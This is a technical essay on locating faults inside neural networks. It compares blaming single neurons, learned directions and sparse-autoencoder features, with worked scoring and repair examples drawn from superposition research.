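# Polysemantic neurons and the search for faults inside neural networks

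## What it means to blame a neuron for a fault

Fault localization is the stage of debugging between noticing that a system fails and repairing it. It ranks the parts of the system by how likely each is to cause the failures. Programmers have had automatic tools for this since the early 2000s, and researchers have since tried the same idea on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts rather than from instructions that someone wrote. A fault in a trained network is whatever inside it causes wrong outputs on some class of inputs, such as images of one digit that a classifier keeps mistaking for another.

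Anyone searching for a fault must first choose a unit of blame, meaning the kind of part that could be faulty. The single neuron is the obvious candidate, and many localization methods use it. But one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can spread over many neurons, so some researchers prefer to blame sets of weights, directions in the network's internal space, or entries in a dictionary learned by a second network (a sparse autoencoder).

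### Neurons and the residual stream

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by an input weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The most familiar choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which the output weights multiply before it reaches the next layer. The input weights and bias therefore determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine how its activity affects the next layer. A repair can change either set of parameters.

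A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a long vector for every position in the text, and each layer adds to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through an attention block, which carries information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains the neurons and works on each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after any layer as the original embedding of the text plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Leaving aside a rescaling step between layers, an analyst can therefore separate the sum into its parts and work out what one neuron contributed.

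Most recent models use a gated version of the neuron. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it, each gated neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them, the gate vector and the input vector, are compared with the residual stream; the third is the output vector, which the neuron adds to it. With x as the rescaled stream, the activation is

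a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the stream. The direction of w_out never changes from one input to the next, only the amount. But that amount can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, since the second factor can take either sign, and then the neuron subtracts its output vector. One gated neuron can therefore push the model towards a word in some contexts and away from it in others.

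### How software tools score a statement

*On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure is a visibly wrong output. An error is a bad internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, which in a program is the bug.

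One example is a short C function that should sort fractions. When it swaps two neighbouring fractions, it mistakenly swaps only the numerators and not the denominators. Suppose a tester runs the function on six inputs and records which blocks of code each run executed and whether the result was correct. One run fails. The blocks that set up the loops ran in the failing run, but they also ran in nearly all the passing ones, so they are not very suspicious. The swapping block is more suspicious because it ran in only three of the six runs, including the failing one. Spectrum-based fault localization uses this kind of comparison to give every block a suspiciousness score.

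The best performer in their comparison was a formula borrowed from molecular biology, the Ochiai coefficient:

Ochiai = a_f / √((a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s))

Here a_f is the number of failing tests in which the part was active, n_f the number of failing tests in which it was not, and a_s the number of successful tests in which it was active. The formula is the geometric mean of two fractions, the share of failing tests in which the part was active and the share of the part's active tests that failed. A part scores 1 only if it is active in every failing test and no others. In the sorting example, the swapping block scores 1/√3, or about 0.58, and no other block scores more than 0.50.

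In that example, later swaps happened to undo the bug's damage on one of the passing inputs, so the test counted as a success and lowered the faulty block's score. Coverage and outcome are only correlated, and the correlation can be weak. On 120 faulty versions of small benchmark programs, Abreu and colleagues found that a programmer following the ranking would still have to inspect about 20% of the code on average. Real bugs are harder to locate. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, ran five such formulas, including Ochiai, on 310 bugs from real Python projects. The developers' fix had changed the top-ranked line in only about 15% of cases, and at least one of the top ten lines in about 47%. In 72% of cases, only one test failed. Even so, Ochiai is still commonly used, as *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion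 Failure* (2025) notes, and it was a natural formula to apply to neural networks.

### DeepFault and the suspicious neuron

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies software fault localization to neural networks by treating each hidden neuron as a program statement. A statement either runs or doesn't, but a neuron's activation is graded, so the method counts a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. A test is an input with a known label, and a failure is a misclassification. Each neuron's hit spectrum consists of four counts (active or inactive, on a success or on a failure), which Ochiai, Tarantula or D* converts into a suspiciousness score.

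Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test images wrong. A neuron active on 40 of those 50, and on 60 of the 950 correct ones, scores 40/√(50 × 100), about 0.57. A neuron active on every image scores 50/√(50 × 1,000), about 0.22, even though it was active on all 50 errors.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on three small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and three trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The digit networks had between 150 and 160 hidden neurons and were at least 95% accurate. The photograph networks were larger and were between 70% and 76% accurate. For each class of image, the researchers picked the most suspicious neurons, from one to ten in the digit networks and from ten to fifty in the others. To validate these choices, they took images that the network classified correctly and altered the pixels by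 at most a tenth of their range to raise the activations of the chosen neurons. They reasoned that if these neurons were defective, exciting them should cause more mistakes than exciting neurons picked at random.

On the digits, exciting the neurons ranked as most suspicious lowered accuracy far more than exciting random ones. In the first network, accuracy was 16% on images altered to excite the single neuron that Ochiai ranked highest, against 59% for a random neuron. In the third, with ten neurons, the figures were 13% and 87%. The results on photographs were mixed. With ten neurons in the first CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 16% for Ochiai, 79% for random choice and 90% for D*, so the neurons D* selected were less harmful than random ones. In the third network, accuracy was 88% for Ochiai's ten neurons and 91% for ten random ones. Eniser and colleagues reported a statistically significant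 advantage over random selection for Tarantula and Ochiai on both datasets, and for D* only on the digits.

DeepFault also spread the random neurons over the layers in much the same way as the suspicious ones, which addresses the worry that the method merely picks late, influential layers. But exciting a neuron until a correct answer turns wrong measures how much the neuron influences the answer, which doesn't show that it caused the original mistakes. If a network sometimes misreads a 4 as a 9, a neuron that detects closed loops will tend to be active on the misread 4s and quiet on the rest. It therefore gets a high score, even if it works perfectly on real 9s. Exciting it makes the network read more 4s as 9s, which counts as confirmation in the validation. Yet the fault might lie earlier, in whatever made an open 4 look closed. DeepFault's experiments never repaired anything, so they could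 not show whether the fault was in the neuron itself or earlier in the network.

The threshold suits a ReLU network well enough, but it would count a gated neuron as inactive when its activation is strongly negative, even though a strongly negative activation matters as much as a strongly positive one.

In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) ranked whole pathways of connected neurons, reasoning that a problem in one neuron affects everything downstream of it. They reported a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault, though this result again relies on synthesized inputs. They also noted, as DeepFault had not, that no classifier is expected to be right every time, so a misclassification doesn't by itself imply a bug. This is a reason to use the word "fault" only when the network goes wrong on a class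 of inputs, and not for every stray error. Arachne and later repair tools shifted the search to individual weights, but *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) still looks for the "faulty neuron", which it defines as a unit together with its weights and bias. That definition rests on the unstated assumption that if a unit is suspicious, its own parameters are what need fixing.

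### Features, directions and superposition

Programmers usually write each statement in a program to do one job. Early researchers studying the insides of neural networks hoped that each neuron would also have one job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects this hope to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the individual neuron as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Researchers then kept finding single neurons, in both artificial and biological networks, that responded to several kinds of thing.

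A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is Python code" or "there is a curve here". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it and did not fully commit to any. They worked with the version that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

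A direction is a fixed combination of neurons, or of residual stream coordinates, treated as a single axis. If a layer represents its features linearly, and feature i has direction W_i and is present with strength x_i, then the layer's activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over all features. A neuron is a direction that lies exactly along one coordinate.

Whether individual axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. In the residual stream they mostly don't. If you rotate all the vectors there and undo the rotation in the weights that take them as input, the model computes exactly what it did before, so no set of axes is special. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result, and the neurons form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons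 but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated features. Barez and colleagues usefully add that the neuron must activate strongly for each one, and that intervening on its activation must change the model's behaviour with respect to each. This would exclude a neuron that activates only weakly in unexpected contexts and has no effect on the output.

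Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, a false signal from one feature in the reading of another. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were rarely present, the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU with a small negative bias can filter that out as long as few features are present at once. When the features were often present, the network gave the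 two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.

A neuron can be polysemantic even in a layer without superposition, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Polysemanticity is something we observe in a neuron, while superposition is a theory about the whole layer. In the simplest case without superposition, a layer has no more features than dimensions and gives each feature its own perpendicular direction, but those directions are rotated away from the neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that this misalignment is expected wherever there is no privileged basis.

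Arithmetic supplies another case. The product of two numbers can be written as

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

so a small network that multiplies can devote some neurons to x + y and others to x − y. Somebody who varies x alone, and then y alone, will find neurons that respond to both and may well call them polysemantic. Yet there are two quantities and two dimensions, with nothing squeezed. Arguably the neurons are perfectly clean here, and the tester is looking for the wrong features. Barez and colleagues also mention a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. For large language models, the survey still classes superposition as a hypothesis.

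If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a change of axes gives each feature its own axis, and an edit along one axis can leave the other features untouched. In superposition there are more features than axes, so no change of axes can separate them all. This overlap can also distort suspiciousness scores, since a neuron may be active in a failing test because of a feature unrelated to the failure.

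A feature can be in superposition even when a single neuron represents it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical set of 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, with no feature shared between neurons. If a model with such neurons mishandled some piece of Python syntax, a search could correctly trace the fault to a single neuron, but setting that neuron to zero would also remove the romance-novel feature it represents.

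### What a unit of blame has to do

That imaginary neuron passes one test and fails another. At least three demands on a unit of blame seem reasonable:

- Changing the unit changes the failing cases. A high correlation with failure is a reason to look, and an intervention is what settles the matter.
- Changing it leaves other behaviour alone, or nearly so. Correct behaviour that a repair breaks is collateral damage.
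- Someone can actually edit it. A neuron's weights are stored in the model and can be overwritten, whereas a direction in the activations is a pattern that many weights jointly produce, and an engineer who wants to change it permanently has to work out which weights to alter.

These demands can conflict. A whole layer easily meets the first and third but falls far short on the second. Meeting the first in an experiment may also not be enough in practice. Barez and colleagues warn that a causally validated mechanism may still not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when one changes.

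Asking which part is to blame also combines three questions: what caused the failure, what explains it to a person, and where to make the repair. In the fraction-sorting program, all three have the same answer. The swapping block causes the bad output, a programmer who reads it understands the problem at once, and the missing line belongs there. But the answers can differ, even in ordinary software. Smytzek and Zeller observe that a measurement can separate passing from failing runs perfectly and still identify a symptom rather than the cause, and that the place where a program's state first goes bad may not be the place to fix.

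In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between cause and repair site in neural networks. They studied language models that write outdated code, for instance by passing a function a parameter that a newer release of the library has removed. Using three models and tasks in Python and Rust, they ranked neurons by how strongly an attribution method tied them to the failure, and separately by how well they could carry a patch (a change to the neuron's output vector). The top neurons in the two rankings had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of only 0.15 to 0.20. For lists of equal length, that means between a quarter and a third of the neurons on one also appear on the other. The attribution method may not identify the true cause, so this doesn't prove that causes and repair sites differ by quite so much, but it weakens the case for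 patching whichever neuron ranks highest for attribution.

To carry a patch well, a neuron must be active when the failure occurs, and its output vector must affect the choice between the right token and the wrong one. Gu and colleagues note that it doesn't matter whether the neuron originally pushed towards the right answer or against it, because the patch can redirect its output in either case.

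## The case against neurons as the unit of blame

Redirecting a neuron's output vector alters everything the neuron does, including functions unrelated to the failure. This matters because there is evidence that many neurons have several functions. The objection to neurons as the unit of blame is that, as a result, fault localization ranks the wrong neurons highest, and editing the right one breaks something else the network does.

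### Cats, cars and dogs

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the neuron was detecting something these have in common, such as a slight resemblance between headlights and eyes, the researchers generated images that excite it as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared property.

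Olah and colleagues also found the reverse, one feature spread over many neurons. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so a failure to tell them apart can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer can still distinguish them.

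Mixing meanings in one neuron also makes connections hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine them separately.

Other researchers have also found neurons hard to interpret. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The post reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 of the explanations, or under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in activation. That figure reflects the limits of short explanations and of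 GPT-4 as well as the messiness of neurons.

Examining the inputs that activate a neuron most can also mislead in the other direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, cites a finding that such inputs look coherent about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. Researchers who favour neurons also reinterpreted the early vision examples in 2026.

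### Why a network would share its neurons

Elhage and colleagues turned the neuron-saving idea into something they could test. Their toy models work on invented data. An input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

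h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the squared error between x′ and x, with extra weight on the features the researchers declared important. Because they made the features themselves, they could check exactly how the network stored each one, which nobody can do for a real classifier.

The network keeps only the m most important features if it has no final ReLU, however sparse the features are. Adding the ReLU lets it pack in more as the features become sparser, first in pairs that point in opposite directions and later in regular shapes such as the pentagon.

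Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to do by hand. Two features, each present (with value 1) with probability p, share a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. One ReLU recovers the first feature from positive values, and another recovers the second from negative values. The network makes an error only when both features are present, because they cancel and it misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and ignoring the other produces an expected squared error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and much better for rare features. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Most things that a classifier or a language model has to recognize are absent from most inputs, so training should strongly favor sharing.

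The hidden layer in this set-up has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with a ReLU there. In that version, some neurons represented a single feature and others represented several, sometimes within the same network. Neurons that represented several became more common as the features became sparser. Elhage and colleagues considered it a significant weakness that the hidden ReLU does no useful work in this version, and they thought it very unclear what would generalize from toy models to real networks.

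### How many features a layer can hold

Theoretical work since 2022 suggests that features can far outnumber neurons. The number of features that can be present at once is tightly limited, and that limit depends on how the next layer reads them.

Suppose a layer represents d features, of which at most k are present at once. Shi and colleagues' survey reports a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single fixed linear map can recover every such combination, to within some tolerance, from a layer whose width is on the order of k² log d. Over a certain range of k, the layer can't be much narrower. If the feature directions are suitably arranged, a width of about k log(d/k) is enough for a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear map but only about doubles it for the sparse search. Doubling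 d barely changes either width. Real layers usually apply a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, and the survey gives no general figure for that case.

Those bounds apply to storing features. The neurons in an MLP block also compute new features, which requires more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that take in many yes-or-no features and output d′ combinations of the form "A and B". If only a few features are present at a time, a layer with a width on the order of log d′ can store the outputs. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any such list of combinations needs a width of at least the order of √(d′ log d′). The features can still far outnumber the neurons, but not exponentially.

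It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. In an experiment that the survey recounts, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When they trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, each feature was spread across five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. A fault in one feature of that second network would involve at least five neurons, each of which also handles about ten other features. But the first network had the same task and the same number of neurons, so having fewer neurons than features doesn't by itself force a network to share neurons among features.

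### Scoring a shared neuron

Imagine a classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves when there is snow in the picture, because its snow feature pushes too hard towards "wolf". A tester runs 1,000 photographs, of which 100 fail and 900 pass. One neuron responds to snow and nothing else, and is active on all 100 failures and on 20 of the passes. Its Ochiai score, the suspiciousness formula that DeepFault took from software debugging, is

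100 / √(100 × 120) ≈ 0.91

Now let the same neuron respond to open sky as well, and let sky appear in 400 of the other passing photographs. The score drops to

100 / √(100 × 520) ≈ 0.44

Another neuron responds to pine trees, which have no effect on the answer but often stand behind the huskies. It is active on 60 failures and 20 passes:

60 / √(100 × 80) ≈ 0.67

The pine neuron now ranks highest, even though the fault hasn't changed and the snow neuron is still active on every failure. Even with only 103 sky pictures (about one passing photograph in nine) instead of 400, the snow neuron scores lower than the pine neuron.

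Spreading a feature over several neurons causes a different problem. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a code for coloured shapes in which neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Each neuron also helps represent other colours or shapes, so no single neuron stands for green, and a method that scores neurons one at a time cannot find one that does. The threshold can make this worse. If a feature of strength 1 spreads evenly over four neurons, each has an activation of only 0.5, because the squares of the activations must add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the feature alone does not make any of the four count as active, and all of them may score zero.

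Some of this problem comes from counting hits rather than from using neurons as the unit. The same problem occurs in software when half the program calls a routine. If a method used only the failing photographs, and estimated each neuron's contribution to "wolf" by attribution or ablation, the sky pictures wouldn't affect the snow neuron's score. A tester could also leave out the sky pictures, but only after discovering that the neuron responds to sky. The scoring example is therefore a stronger argument against hit counts than against neurons, though the problem with repairs is harder to avoid.

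### Repairing a shared neuron

Suppose that the layer has just two neurons and represents three features in them, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

- fur = (1, 0)
- snow = (−1/2, 0.866)
- grass = (−1/2, −0.866)

The activations must be able to go negative, as those of gated neurons can. Snow is again the faulty feature.

To remove a unit direction v from an activation vector h, you subtract the part of h that lies along v, which leaves h − (v · h)v. If h contains a single feature with unit direction w, the reading of that feature along its own direction falls from 1 to

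w · (w − (v · w)v) = 1 − (v · w)²

The feature therefore loses a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the removed direction, v. Zeroing a neuron is the special case where v is the neuron's own axis.

| Edit | Loss to fur | Loss to snow (faulty) | Loss to grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero neuron 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Remove the snow direction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

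The totals match because the sum of the squared cosines is vᵀWWᵀv, and for directions spread this evenly, WWᵀ is d/m times the identity matrix. Such a set of directions is called a tight frame. Whichever direction v you remove, the features lose a total of d/m, which is 3/2 here. Tight frames have the smallest total squared overlap that d unit vectors in m dimensions can have, as Shi and colleagues explain, so this result isn't due to an unlucky arrangement.

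The choice of unit therefore determines how the damage is divided between the faulty feature and the others. Because the sum is fixed, the edit that removes the most from the faulty feature also removes the least from the others. Removing the snow direction eliminates the whole fault and causes 0.5 in collateral damage. Zeroing neuron 2 eliminates three quarters of the fault and causes 0.75 in collateral damage, all of it to grass.

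By setting neuron 2 to zero, the neuron edit also puts snow and grass at the same point, (−1/2, 0), so no later layer can tell them apart. The totals don't show this loss. After the direction edit, fur and grass point in opposite directions, so a pair of ReLUs can still separate them unless they occur together.

Removing a faulty feature's direction from a wide layer can do very little damage to each of the other features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, each of length 1, spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. Removing one feature's direction takes away 10 units of squared length in total. The faulty feature accounts for 1 of these, and the other 9 are spread over 9,999 features, which lose less than a thousandth each on average. Zeroing a neuron also takes away 10 units, but if the neuron mainly serves a dozen features, most of the loss falls on those dozen.

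A more careful repair subtracts snow only when snow seems to be present. It takes the reading s = snow · h and replaces h with h − ReLU(s) × snow. Fur or grass alone gives a reading of −1/2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so h doesn't change. Snow alone gives a reading of 1, so the repair removes it entirely. The repair works perfectly as long as the features occur one at a time.

But the classifier fails on huskies in snow, where fur and snow occur together. Fur contributes −1/2 to the reading and brings it down to 1/2, so the repair removes only half of the snow. The reading afterwards is zero, so an engineer who checked the repair with the same reading would conclude that it had worked. If all three features occur at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one.

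A single ReLU neuron could carry out this conditional repair, with the snow direction as its input weights and the negative of that direction as its output vector. An engineer could add such a neuron to a network with a residual stream, so a neuron may be a good place to put a repair even if no existing neuron is to blame.

The example favors directions in one respect, because it assumes that the snow direction is known exactly. The architecture fixes a neuron's axis, but a direction has to be estimated. Neuron 2's axis is only 30 degrees from the snow direction, so an estimate that was 30 degrees off would remove no more of the fault than zeroing the neuron does. If fur had been the faulty feature, zeroing neuron 1 would have been the ideal edit, because fur lies exactly along that neuron's axis. How much the objection to blaming neurons matters in practice depends on how features lie relative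 to neurons in the networks people use.

### Measuring the mixing in an image classifier

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 channels in its last stage. A channel is one neuron's calculation repeated across the image. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to turn each patch into a vector, then grouped the vectors into two to five clusters.

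Three scores then measured how well the clusters separate, how closely they match the image labels, and how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second best. Gupta and Kumar rescaled each score so that 0.5 means chance level, then multiplied the three. A channel with no real structure should therefore get about 0.125.

The median channel in the last stage scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the stage before it. In one high-scoring channel, the top patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. A lower-scoring channel responded consistently to dog faces. For each of ten high-scoring channels, the researchers also replaced the image patch that excited the channel most. Activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster, and fell when it came from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel.

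This is reasonable evidence that some channels in a large classifier respond to more than one kind of thing, but the index gives no estimate of how many. There are other problems:

- Most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters, but the search started at two, so one was never an option.
- The chance comparison for cluster separation rotates all the vectors together. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it's hard to know what the near-perfect result on that component means.
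- The rankings are unstable. The ranking from 40 patches per channel had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking from 50, and changing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 on the text-description score.

The scoring may also account for part of the rise with depth, because one of the scores uses class labels and later channels are closer to those labels. I also find the swap experiment puzzling as evidence of mixing. The patches in both clusters were chosen because they strongly excited the channel, so a channel that responded equally to both kinds should have stayed active when a patch of one kind replaced the other.

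### Failures that come from the overlap itself

Overlap could also cause failures when every feature works as it should. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still classify it correctly. Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition makes such attacks easier. Without overlap, an attacker can raise a feature's reading only by raising the feature itself, but overlap lets the attacker also raise it by changing many other features slightly, each in whichever direction helps. If a feature overlaps with 99 others by 0.2 each, the best attack of a given size shifts its reading 2.2 times as far as an attack on the feature alone, before any bias or ReLU. In their toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

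Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. In networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks easier, though vulnerability dropped sharply where features sat in opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

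Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks that had to compress 6, 30 or 90 classes into a third as many dimensions and then pick the class with the most evidence. They used the overlaps between the directions representing the classes to predict the most effective alteration of the input, and compared it with the one a standard attack algorithm found. The two had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random alterations. The share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of directions became more alike. Shi and colleagues note that all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the networks had as many dimensions as features. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary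 for this kind of weakness.

In these small networks, each feature's direction works on ordinary inputs, and the failure comes from the angles between directions. There is no broken part to rank, so blaming a neuron makes little sense, and blaming a single direction isn't much better. The overlap between directions also casts doubt on how DeepFault checked its rankings, because altering pixels to excite the suspicious neurons is very close to an adversarial attack. In a network with a lot of overlap, such alterations could excite many unrelated features along with the chosen neurons.

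The link is less tidy in trained classifiers. In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to count features without knowing them in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, work out each dictionary feature's share p_i of the total activation, and calculate

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If 50 dictionary features have equal shares and the rest have none, F is 50. If a few dominate, F is much lower. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the number of effective features per neuron.

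Training against attacks did not always reduce the feature count, as it should have if superposition caused adversarial weakness in any simple way. With two classes, the count rose to as much as double, but with ten it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, trained on small colour photographs, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in late ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become more robust by adding features, and those without it by dropping them. Their study and Gorton and Lewis's used different proxies for superposition, neither of which measures it directly, so the conflict may be partly due to the measurements.

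### The small networks where localization seemed to work

DeepFault's clearest successes came from digit classifiers with 150 to 160 hidden neurons in total. Bereska and colleagues tested the closest comparison, one-layer digit classifiers with 8 to 512 hidden neurons. Under adversarial training, those with 8 to 32 neurons lost features and those with 128 or more gained them, even when they had to recognize all ten digits. Bereska and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the narrow networks lacked room for their features. DeepFault's networks divide their neurons among several layers, so they may well lack room too. But the method Bereska and colleagues used to measure features is reliable only for comparing networks under the same settings, so it can't establish that a digit classifier has more features than neurons.

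The amount of sharing varies widely from task to task. Networks that reverse or sort short sequences never had more than about one effective feature per neuron. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these networks further, the networks lost features and eventually stopped working, probably because such tasks use most of their features all the time. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features peaked at about 20 per neuron, in an early MLP layer. If digit classifiers are closer to the sorting networks, DeepFault may have worked because there was little sharing to interfere with it, and its success would be a poor guide to language models. If they are closer to Pythia, sharing was probably already diluting DeepFault's scores, as in the snow example.

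Even a low feature count doesn't guarantee that single neurons are safe to blame. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, cut the count by up to half in small networks trained on a logic task. Bereska and colleagues suspect that these networks store each feature in several neurons as backups. If so, zeroing one neuron would change very little, and an engineer testing neurons one at a time could wrongly rule out every neuron that carries the fault.

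## The case for blaming learned directions and dictionary features

Tests of single neurons can miss backup copies of a feature, but together the neurons that hold those copies form a direction, and removing that direction removes every copy. This is the simplest argument for blaming features rather than single neurons. In the husky example, the fault is that snow pushes the answer too hard towards "wolf", which would be true whether the network represented snow with one neuron or fifty. On this view, an engineer should find the direction that represents snow and edit it, whichever neurons it involves.

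An engineer has to estimate a feature's direction from data. Engineers commonly do this by fitting a single direction to labelled examples or by training a second network to find thousands or millions of directions without labels.

### Directions fitted to labels

Suppose an engineer has 500 photographs with snow and 500 without. She runs them all through the classifier, records the activation vector h at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

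d = mean(h with snow) − mean(h without snow)

She could instead train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from w · h + b while the network stays fixed. The weight vector w is her estimate of the direction.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If the snowy photographs also contain more pine trees, the fitted direction will mix snow with pine. Even a direction that represents only snow may have nothing to do with the failure. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers and point out that finding information in a layer doesn't explain how the model uses it. To learn whether snow causes the mistakes, the engineer has to remove d and check whether the model then labels the huskies correctly.

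The need for labels is a bigger obstacle when nobody knows the cause yet. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object that supervised methods make researchers "begin with the answer", because they must first collect data that isolates the suspected feature. The engineer could label photographs by whether the classifier got them right, which requires no theory of the cause. But the direction learned from those labels would capture everything that tends to accompany failure, including the pine trees.

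### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the need for labels by learning a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

Here σ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most strengths to zero. Column i of W_D is the direction of dictionary feature i, and f_i is its activation. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimize

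L = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant that sets how much sparsity matters. The dictionaries had 64 times as many entries as x had coordinates, so there were infinitely many ways to rebuild any x, just as adding equal amounts of fur, snow and grass changes nothing in the three-feature layer. The second term favours explanations that use a few features weakly over those that use many strongly. The columns of W_D must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower this term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

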